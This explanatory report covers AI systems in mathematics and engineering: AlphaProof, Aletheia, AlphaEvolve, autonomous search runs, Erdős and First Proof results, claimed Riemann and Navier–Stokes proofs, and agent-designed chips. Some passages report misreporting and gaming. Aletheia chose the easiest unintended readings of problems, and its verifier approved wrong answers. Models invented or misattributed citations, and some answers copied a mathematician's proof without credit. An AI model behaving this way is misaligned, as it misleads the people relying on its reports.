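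For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on them before returning to the original. This helps, but it takes much more computing. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved 33.2% with an average of two TPU-minutes per problem, 43.7% with twelve TPU-hours and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days. The last result took 360,000 times as much computing as the first, for less than double the success rate.

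At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. People first translated the problems into Lean. Some problems, such as "find all functions with this property", asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a Gemini model guessed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest.

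### Aletheia: checking in ordinary language

AlphaProof can only work on a problem once someone has stated it in Lean. Putting a proof into Lean is often harder than finding the informal proof, according to *OpenProver* (2026). Aletheia, the DeepMind agent that worked through the Erdős problems, avoids both difficulties by writing and checking proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

The system has three parts, all of which use Gemini models. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it for mistakes, and a reviser tries to fix them. This cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset number of attempts.

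Feng and colleagues found that a model can often catch its own mistakes if it checks only the finished solution, without seeing the reasoning that led to it. They suggest two possible explanations. Training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing when it doesn't know the answer. Or the long chain of reasoning may mislead it, since a model that has just read pages of argument for a conclusion will rate that conclusion as more likely. They did not establish which explanation is right.

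The separate verifier also lets Aletheia decline to answer. On 30 olympiad-style problems, without tools, it returned 29 solutions, which averaged 96% of the marks. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those were correct, so it solved roughly half the exercises. These results are useful to a mathematician who has time to check the solutions, but up to 18% of those it approved were wrong.

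Giving the underlying model more time to reason raised its scores on olympiad problems until they levelled off. It also raised scores on the PhD-level exercises, but from a much lower starting point. Feng and colleagues concluded that extra computing alone would not be enough for research and turned to tools.

Without web search, the model often invented papers. Asked about a particular knot, it cited "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent article, complete with two authors, a journal and page numbers. Internet access alone did not stop this, but after DeepMind also trained the model extensively to use search, it rarely made up titles or authors. It still misreported real papers. In one answer, it credited a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it. Such mistakes are harder to catch because a reader who looks up the reference will find it. Letting the model run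 Python code made little difference to its calculation errors, probably because it already made few.

### AlphaEvolve: breeding programs

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for solutions with a method modeled on natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of computer programs, each representing a possible solution. A language model changes some of the better programs to make new versions. An evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next generation.

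Always keeping the highest-scoring programs could leave the population full of near-copies of one program, which may not lead to better ones. AlphaEvolve therefore balances score against variety in features such as length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, whereas the evaluator in AlphaEvolve gives each program a score. AlphaEvolve can therefore build on the failed attempts that come closest to the goal. This suits engineering, where a design can be 5% lighter or faster without being the best possible.

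Mathematicians have mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for solutions, rather than programs that are themselves solutions. The evaluator runs each search program for a fixed time and scores the best object it finds. One call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of guesses by ordinary code, each of which takes little compute.

A person still has to supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions, which meant that much of their thinking about the problem went into the evaluator.

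Newer systems let the model control more of the search. In AlphaEvolve, the language model only suggests changes inside a loop that people designed. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes an agent that runs the search itself, with a verifier to score the results. Other systems, such as AlphaProof Nexus, combine the approaches. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus evolves a population of unfinished Lean proofs, uses language models to pick the most promising, and calls AlphaProof to fill gaps.

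It is not clear how much of this design people need to do. Moalla and colleagues found that their simple loop usually matched or beat more elaborate systems that used the same model at a similar cost. One earlier system needed a specially designed workflow and a $1,000 budget for the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. h1 solved it with a single model for $81.52. Moalla and colleagues expect newer models to need even less guidance, although people still designed h1's tools and instructions with some care.

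### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

These systems can succeed even if each guess is very unlikely to work. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts.

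But those 300 attempts will contain about three correct answers and 297 wrong ones, so the result is useful only if the verifier can tell them apart. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the system stops at the first answer that the verifier accepts, the probability that this answer is correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.01, this is about 50%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so trying more times makes the system more likely to return an answer but doesn't make a returned answer more likely to be right. On a harder problem, with p = 0.0001, about 1% of the answers the same verifier accepts would be right. If the statement is false, every proof it accepts is wrong.

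Formal proof is attractive mainly because Lean's kernel should accept almost no invalid proofs of the statement it is given, though it can't check whether that statement is the intended one. A verifier that works in ordinary language makes more mistakes, and they matter most on the hardest problems, where correct answers are rare.

The first formula also assumes that p is the same for every attempt at a given problem. A reported success rate of 1% might mean that the model has a 1% chance on every problem, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others. Repeated attempts help a lot in the first case but not at all in the second. Real systems fall somewhere in between. On one open Erdős problem, number 125, all sixteen attempts by h1 ended with Lean running out of time, while AlphaProof Nexus solved it with the same model.

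A system can also spend its budget on one long attempt. On five other Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found that single long attempts with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including the failures. Matching that rate with sets of three shorter attempts cost $202, though repeated shorter attempts did better at larger budgets. Every system in the comparison had solved each of these problems at least once, so the success rate on open problems should be far lower. When the same team ran h1 on 236 conjectures they had selected as open, it settled eight, or about 3%.

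### One unattended run

*Infinity Machine* gives an unusually full account of a system going through the whole process alone. The system's creator, an independent researcher, launched its first autonomous run on 26 October 2026 and did not intervene. He used the default goal, which is to beat a record that software can check exactly. The run took 1 hour 42 minutes and cost $9.86.

The scout, the agent that picks the problem, chose one about codes that survive lost data. The aim is to find the largest set of 16-bit strings in which the receiver can still identify any string after any two of its bits go missing. The scout found a 2026 paper with a set of 215 strings and took this as the record. It wrote a verifier and chose a published set of 208 strings as the starting point.

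| Phase | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and writing the task | $3.14 | Record given as 215 |
| First audit | $1.32 | Rejected the task because the record was out of date |
| Repairing the task | $0.85 | Record and starting point changed to 223 |
| Second audit | $0.58 | Approved the task |
| Search | $3.46 | Six agent runs, none of which found 224 strings |
| Independent check | $0.19 | Confirmed the set of 223 |
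| Report | $0.32 | Claimed a tie with the record and no improvement |

The first audit was the most important phase. A fresh agent searched the web and found a public leaderboard with sets of 216 to 223 strings. It downloaded the largest set and confirmed that it was valid. The agent also wrote 18 files designed to fool the verifier, and the verifier rejected all of them. *Infinity Machine* claims that without the audit, the system would have rediscovered one of the public sets and announced it as a new record. This is likely but not certain, because nobody ran the search from the old starting point.

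The search was less impressive. Its agents wrote fast programs that tested about 190 million changes per second on each processor core, and others that removed a few dozen strings at a time and looked for the best replacements. But in the last round, the harness gave both agents a "conservative" strategy, and both returned the existing set unchanged. The final checker then wrote its own test without seeing the original verifier. Two strings are confusable if deleting two bits from each can leave the same 14 bits. The longest sequence that any pair shared was 13 bits, so no two were confusable.

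The run found nothing new, but it avoided a false claim. About 60% of the money went to choosing the problem and checking the task, and 35% went to the search.

The researcher launched two more runs that day, this time naming the table of records to work on. One run searched for a smaller sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. The other searched for a larger code of a different kind. Both tied the existing record. The three runs together cost $27.42.

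The sorting run contained a mistake that none of the checks caught. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record for 31 inputs is 180, but the scout had written the scoring range backwards. A network with 180 comparisons scored 0.455, and one with 179, a new record, would have scored 0.364. The system reports its highest-scoring solution, so it would have left the discovery unreported. It never found such a network, so the mistake did no harm. The checks had tested whether the verifier accepted the right objects, but not whether better objects got higher scores.

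All the new results in *Infinity Machine* came from other campaigns, in which the researcher chose the problem, wrote the verifier and updated the agents' notes between sessions. He reported his own work, and three runs are too few to estimate how often the autonomous version would succeed. But the runs suggest that a system can now go from a one-paragraph goal to a checked report for about $10, and that the main difficulty is producing a report worth reading.

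### Why cheap checking came first

All these methods need a lot of checking. A mathematician who spent an hour reading each of 300 attempted proofs would need seven and a half weeks of full-time work. The verifier for the sorting network tested all 2^31 possible inputs of zeros and ones in about 15 seconds, so checking 300 networks would take an hour and a quarter. When the same system worked on a chip design, each full evaluation took 10 to 12 minutes on eight processor cores, so 300 designs would take at least 50 hours, which is slower but still practical. A design that someone has to build and test in a laboratory could take days or months per attempt.

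Automatic checking also helps with training. AlphaProof could learn from millions of attempts because Lean checked them without human help. In fields without automatic checking, reliable feedback is scarcer, so models improve more slowly and their guesses are less likely to be right.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this approach works only in fields that have evaluators. Algorithms, proofs and code have good ones, but they don't make up all of mathematics or engineering, because someone also has to decide what deserves an evaluator.

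The autonomous runs show that systems are still limited in how they choose problems. The first scout chose from catalogues of problems that people had already judged worth solving, and it chose badly, picking a record that many agents had been working on for weeks. A careful search can usually establish whether a problem is open, but no program can look up whether solving it would matter, because that depends on what people would do with the answer.

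Building a theory is even harder. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems draw on a fixed set of mathematical concepts, while research keeps adding new ones. They call mathematical taste an open research question for AI.

The history of polyhedra shows what adding a concept involves. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Later mathematicians found exceptions, such as a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the total is 0. They asked what made the exceptions different and found that the total depends on the number of holes, g, with V − E + F = 2 − 2g. Henri Poincaré proved this corrected formula in 1895. Making "hole" precise led to homology, a way of describing shapes with algebra that mathematicians now use far beyond polyhedra. A system that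 only tries to prove or disprove statements would have disproved Euler's conjecture and moved on without developing this concept.

An evaluator for that kind of work is hard to write because the loop needs a score immediately, while the value of a concept often becomes clear only after people have used it for years. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by giving their systems expert intuitions about one area, which makes the systems less general.

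*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cambridge system that combines an agent proposing conjectures from data with a sceptical agent and a test of whether the conjectures can be proved. Failed proofs influence the system's next conjectures. It recovered the link between Euler's formula and homology from data about surfaces and some linear algebra. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and the results supported their view that interesting concepts come from the interaction between conjecture, proof and counterexample.

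That is encouraging evidence that a system can arrive at a good concept without a direct score for how interesting it is. But the researchers knew which concept they were hoping for. They also supplied the data as matrices that record how corners, edges and triangles fit together, which is close to the form modern mathematicians use to define homology, whereas Euler had to work out what to count.

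## What have AI systems proved, and how much of the work was theirs?

In December 2025 AI systems were settling Erdős problems that few people had looked at closely. By November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In all the cases below, people chose the problems and decided what to publish. What else they did varies a lot, and the evidence about it is weakest for the biggest results.

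### Eigenweights and the 700 Erdős problems

The eigenweights paper came out of a test of Google's models, Feng and colleagues report. The mathematicians studying eigenweights could calculate some of these constants but had no general formula. They knew the answer for one family, which became the test question. At first every model failed. Then the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO got it right, and the mathematicians liked its proof enough to replace their own. They gave Aletheia the general case, which it solved with algebraic combinatorics.

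Gemini Deep Think, using the same underlying model as Aletheia and about as much computing, failed on all three queries behind the paper, so Aletheia's loop of writing, checking and revising seems to have mattered. But the paper came from one test question that happened to go well. The models made no progress by themselves on most of the research-level questions in the same testing effort.

The run on 700 Erdős problems gives a fairer picture, because the team reported what happened to every answer.

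| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier approved | 212 |
| of which: too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| of which: fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| of which: right only on a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| of which: right on the intended reading | 13 |

Only four of the 13 good answers contained anything new. Aletheia solved problems 652 and 1051 and answered one part of each of two others. In four more cases it found its own proof, but someone had already published a solution. In the remaining five it found the solution in existing papers. The experts judged that none of the four new answers would make a research paper by itself.

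Aletheia's own verifier had approved all 137 wrong answers. On PhD-level exercises, more than 82% of the answers Aletheia returned were right. In the Erdős run, 31.5% of the 200 graded answers were right, and only 6.5% were right and addressed the real question. The formula for repeated attempts predicts a drop like this when right answers are rarer. The Erdős run also used an older and weaker version of Gemini, which may explain part of the gap.

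The 50 misreadings have a different cause. When a problem could be read in more than one way, Aletheia tended to pick the easiest reading to answer, even if any expert would have seen that Erdős didn't mean it.

Some of the problems were also easier than their age suggests. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues concluded that many of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, so being open for decades is weak evidence that a problem is hard.

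In January 2026 Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, solved another Erdős problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with no earlier solution found. Aristotle's proof, written in Lean, was hard to read. ChatGPT then wrote much of the readable version, and the paper's human author checked it by hand. At DeepMind, by contrast, people wrote the papers themselves.

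Sometimes the AI system supplies the big ideas and people do the technical work. While studying a model of two kinds of interacting gas molecules, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo got a high-level plan from Aletheia and worked out the rigorous proof themselves. In places, all they kept of Aletheia's work was the statements it had proposed.

### First Proof and its rule for autonomy

Academic mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI systems on problems whose solutions were not online. In February 2026 they posted ten statements they had proved in their own research but not published, and gave everyone about a week to prove them. This first batch had no rules about human help and no official grading.

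Feng and colleagues pasted in the problems unchanged and ran Aletheia twice, using a different model each time. Aletheia answered the same six problems in both runs. By majority expert opinion, four answers were right in one run and five in the other. The team reports six out of ten by counting the better answer to each problem, although the experts disagreed about one of the six.

Picking the better answer takes expertise. On Problem 7, one run produced a correct proof and the other a proof with a fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error "highly concealed". Before testing whether an AI checker could find it, the researchers cut the faulty answer down to its opening proof and spelled out an assumption that specialists take for granted.

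OpenAI claimed that six of its own answers were very likely right. One soon turned out to be flawed, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts accept the other five. They add that OpenAI has admitted giving its model undisclosed human guidance. Feng and colleagues work for a competitor, but if they are right, OpenAI's five correct answers are not directly comparable to Aletheia's six, because Aletheia worked alone and OpenAI's model had an unknown amount of help.

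*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists the autonomy of systems in the first batch as "not verified". For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received ten problems and had 24 hours to return finished documents without further contact with people. The organisers also required publicly available models, open code and complete logs. They describe the resulting autonomy as "near-guaranteed".

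ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams took part. The four systems produced 39 answers, which about 30 specialists graded without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. For two others, the systems produced answers that might work after substantial human repair. No system made real progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry. Because seven is the combined score of all four systems, a mathematician using just one of them should expect fewer solutions.

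The best answers were very good. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. But referees often complained that the systems handled routine steps in great detail and then rushed the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or papers that didn't contain the result. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof that Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had already published for a similar question. Several answers copied his terminology and labels, and in places his phrasing line by line, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who submitted this would have been accused of plagiarism.

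The choice of problems could bias the score in either direction. Leading models had failed on all ten in 30-minute trials, which made the set harder than a random sample of research questions. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, and researchers usually don't know in advance that a short proof exists.

The second batch is the best evidence so far of what these systems can do without help. But its rules excluded unreleased models, which produced most of the famous results that followed. For those results, the public mostly has to rely on companies' own accounts of how much people contributed.

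### Two counterexamples

In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and grids do somewhat better. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A disproof needs one fixed value of ε and a way to build ever larger sets of points that exceed the bound. The model found such a construction for a problem Erdős had chosen.

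In July Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about maps built from polynomials. According to the conjecture, such a map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point, is a constant other than zero. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

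A counterexample is much easier to check than a long proof. A reader can calculate the determinant, then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place and so has no inverse.

Reports differ over who found the counterexample. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) calls it "Claude-generated", while HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof With Anthropic AI* reports that Alpöge used Claude to help find it. Both could easily describe the same conversation, but they give Claude very different shares of the credit.

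### A paper signed by Claude

In August Anthropic released a paper on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had shown that this holds for at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros. The new paper raised that figure to 67.2%, Freedom Bunker reports. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

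Claude is the paper's only listed author, but a note describes everyone's role. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. One version states, "The argument and its verification are the author’s." Another version, also signed by Claude, says that Furman and Alpöge independently rederived the argument and that Eric Easley organised the Lean formalisation. A reader who saw only the version quoted here might think that Claude had done nearly all the checking.

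The result was also a by-product of failure. The original request concerned the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Claude couldn't resolve, according to Anthropic.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. For a fluid such as water, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

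Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and f any outside force. The problem is whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unlimited space or in a box that repeats in every direction. Statements C and D say that in these two settings some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. Its result therefore meets Clay's definition of the problem but doesn't show that a smooth flow can break down without an outside force.

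The force f can be chosen, but it must stay smooth even at the moment when the other terms in the equation become infinite. It is therefore not enough to take any flow that breaks down, put it into the equation and solve for f. For f to stay smooth, the other terms have to cancel almost perfectly. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that tightens towards a point while stretching along its axis, and its enormous terms cancel this way.

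OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal system. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and found a breakdown there too. OpenAI then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. They found the proof after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages to one another, and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean.

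People chose the problem, and a rumour influenced their choice. IBTimes Australia says that OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related problem. Mint says that the project started on 28 August and that the rumour arrived on 1 September. These accounts could both be roughly right, since the agents finished the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run on 5 September, which means it began on 1 or 2 September. The rumour could have mattered even if it contained no mathematics, because hearing that someone has solved a related problem is a good reason to devote a lot of computing power to this one.

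Alpöge and Buckmaster had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They published on the same day as OpenAI, earlier than they wanted. In a statement described in Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, Buckmaster said OpenAI had started working on the problem only after hearing about his work and had pressed him to accept publication arrangements that he refused. He also said OpenAI had twice asked him to remove Alpöge from a paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms.

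OpenAI says it contacted the two after finishing its own proof, to suggest a joint announcement, and only then learned that they had solved a different problem. It recognises that their result on the forced Euler equations came first. The two sides broadly agree about who proved what but disagree about how OpenAI behaved. More detailed records of the agents' work wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about conversations between people.

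### The October manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts of 6 October came from one internal OpenAI model working through about 4,000 problems that people had posed. They covered 372 of those problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and had formalised 300 of the remaining 719 in Lean. Under OpenAI's standard procedure, the model did most of the writing, but the work behind the most famous result didn't follow it.

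That result is the "quasi-Riemann" theorem. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros on one line, while the quasi-Riemann theorem only confines them to a strip. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) describes two manuscripts. One limits the real part of any zero to at most 7/8, and the other has a weaker limit of 11/12. People edited the 11/12 manuscript for readability, and it builds on earlier techniques by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. Dunn believed the 11/12 proof was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it in late October.

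These fractions control how far the number of primes can be from the standard estimate. If no zero has real part above θ, the error for the numbers up to x is at most about x^θ, ignoring constants and logarithms. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. When x is a trillion, x^θ is about 32 billion for θ = 7/8, nearly as large as the number of primes itself, and one million for θ = 1/2, the smallest value possible. The quasi-Riemann bound becomes useful for much larger numbers, and having any fixed limit below 1 was a big advance, but most of the distance from 1 to the Riemann hypothesis's 1/2 remained.

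Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but hadn't managed to put together. At first sight, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis, which appeared six weeks later, used "completely different ingredients".

### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

Alpöge had been planning an approach to the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. His approach started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument, a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers.

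Stepanov's method limits how many points there can be by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, meaning that each zero counts m times, then mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m. Higher multiplicity therefore gives a better bound. Multiplicity can be checked with derivatives. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1, and its first two derivatives are also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of the derivative.

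In the letter announcing the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a "toy setting". One was new and gave a very simple proof of a known relative of the hypothesis. He says he guided the work to the right situation resembling the toy case, and that Claude then "began to leave me in awe". The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so about a thousand lifts if X is a million.

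News reports divide the credit for this idea differently. Hindustan Times says Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out its length. Freedom Bunker presents the whole step as Claude's. The letter says ideas from the toy setting "led us" to consider chaining theta lifts, and credits only the length specifically to Claude. It also says there were tens of comparable moments, but describes only this one.

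The best available account of Claude's contribution comes partly from Claude. Alpöge says Claude compiled the timeline, in which the recorded steps took 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits he isn't an expert in some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He took his description of those parts from a machine-written summary, and it "might make zero sense", according to a footnote.

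Alpöge also had interests of his own. He works for Anthropic and announced the proof the day after its shares began trading, although he says the timing was "horrible" and a cynical explanation of it would be false. He might exaggerate what the company's model did because he is an employee, or his own part because he is a mathematician. His admission that he doesn't understand everything makes it less likely that he exaggerated his own part.

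It is unclear whether Claude could have done this without the mathematician's guidance. Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis in August with guidance from someone else, which suggests that his guidance mattered. But IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the November announcement did not name the version of Claude, and a better model could explain the difference just as well as a better guide. A proper test would give the same model the bare problem, without the toy setting, and allow it as much time.

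Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. The comparison fits Alpöge's account of the steering fairly well, but it doesn't fit the last part of the proof, which Alpöge could not fully explain. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Terence Tao noted that the proof at least had a human author to consult, unlike OpenAI's October papers.

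Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, but it still had no readable version. Alpöge soon apologised for joking that a written draft ran to a quarter of a million pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he told critics of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, was writing an explanation with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft of 22 November had 265 pages and several gaps.

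### Who made the five decisions

| Case | Chose the problem | Found the answer | Checked it | Wrote it up | Decided on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | Mathematicians | Aletheia | Aletheia and people | A mathematician | People |
| 700 Erdős problems | Erdős and DeepMind's team | Aletheia | Aletheia, then mathematicians | People | DeepMind's team |
| Erdős problem 728 | Erdős | Aristotle | Lean | A person, with ChatGPT | People |
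| First Proof, second batch | Mathematicians | Four AI systems | Expert referees | The AI systems | The organisers |
| Zeta zeros, August | Jarred Sumner | Claude, with his guidance | Claude, mathematicians and Lean | Claude | Anthropic |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, after a rumour | About 10,000 agents | Lean, with a second model | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| October manuscripts | People, then OpenAI | An internal model | Lean for 300 of 719 | Mostly the model | OpenAI |
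| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Claude, with Alpöge steering | Lean and independent specialists | Unfinished | Alpöge, after consulting Anthropic |

People were involved at the start and end of the work in every row. Academics chose the First Proof problems and published all the answers, but for the four largest results, the AI company or its employee controlled when everyone else learned of them. A company that controls the release also decides how much to publish about the work behind the result.

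A paper's list of authors reflects the company's policy more than who did the mathematics. DeepMind allows only human authors, OpenAI listed none in October, and Anthropic published one result under Claude's name and left an employee to present the next as joint work. The note in Claude's August paper is more useful because it lists people and what each did.

### How much do the successes hide?

Announcements make these systems look more reliable than they are. In trials that count every attempt at open problems, most attempts fail. Aletheia found something new on four of 700 problems, or 0.6%. Meta's h1 settled 3% of the conjectures its makers selected as open, and OpenAI's October model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9%. Newer models probably account for some of this rise, but the three teams used different problems, budgets and definitions of success, so the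 figures don't show how fast the systems are improving.

First Proof's scores of six and seven out of ten look far better mainly because someone had already proved every statement on the list. A system that solves most problems of that kind can save mathematicians a lot of time on steps they expect to work, but it can still fail on nearly every open question.

Aletheia's failures on other problems don't affect whether its solution to problem 1051 is valid, but they do affect how much a mathematician should trust its next answer and how much work it takes to find the good answers. DeepMind's mathematicians graded 200 answers to find 13 good ones, which is about 15 for each good answer and 50 for each answer with something new in it.

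The objection is hardest to test for the most famous results. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried that week, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The rest included the successful work on Euler, but the totals don't show how much of the remainder produced no result. For the Riemann hypothesis, the record contains one failure in August and one success in November. Many other people have surely asked an AI system to prove it and got nothing useful, but they had no reason to announce that. Alpöge's success therefore can't show how often another mathematician with the same model would manage something similar.

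## What have AI systems designed, and where did people still step in?

By late 2026, AI systems had designed processors, rewritten a large program in another programming language, and written virus genomes that worked in a laboratory. People chose each goal, supplied most of what the systems used to judge designs, and did the physical work.

### How engineers design a chip

Chip design starts with a specification and ends with a layout file, an exact drawing of every layer of the circuit that a factory can print in silicon.

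| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Specification | People state what the chip must do and how fast, small and power-efficient it must be |
| Architecture | Engineers divide the chip into parts and decide how the parts work together |
| Logic design | Engineers describe the circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog |
| Verification | Simulators run the circuits on test programs to look for bugs |
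| Synthesis | Software turns the description into a network of logic gates |
| Placement and routing | Software gives every gate a position and draws the wires between them |
| Timing closure | Engineers revise the design until every signal arrives on time |
| Tape-out | The company sends the layout file to a factory |

Developing a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Verification often takes more than half the money, because a company can't fix a finished chip with a patch. After a 2017 bug in Intel's Atom C2000 processor, Cisco alone set aside $125 million to replace affected products, according to *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023).

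Timing problems cause many of the late changes. A processor's clock ticks at a fixed rate, and each signal has to get through its part of the circuit before the next tick, which at 1.6 GHz comes 0.625 nanoseconds later. One slow path therefore limits the whole chip's speed, and fixing it can mean redoing work that engineers had already verified.

### A processor from 219 words

In December 2025 the startup Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word document describing a simple processor called VerCore. The document listed the instructions the processor should support and specified a five-stage pipeline, the connections to memory, a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz and a maximum average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Verkor also supplied manuals, layout tools and Spike, a program that simulates how processors based on RISC-V, the open standard VerCore follows, should behave.

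The agent wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then built and tested each module. Next it ran programs on the whole processor and compared every result with Spike's. In one test, the processor wrote to register 5 when its next write should have been to register 2, and the agent traced the error to jumps. A pipelined processor fetches the next instruction before finishing the current one. When a program jumps elsewhere, the processor has to discard the fetched instruction, but VerCore was executing it.

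The agent also had to balance the clock rate against the number of cycles per instruction, because

instructions per second = clock rate ÷ cycles per instruction.

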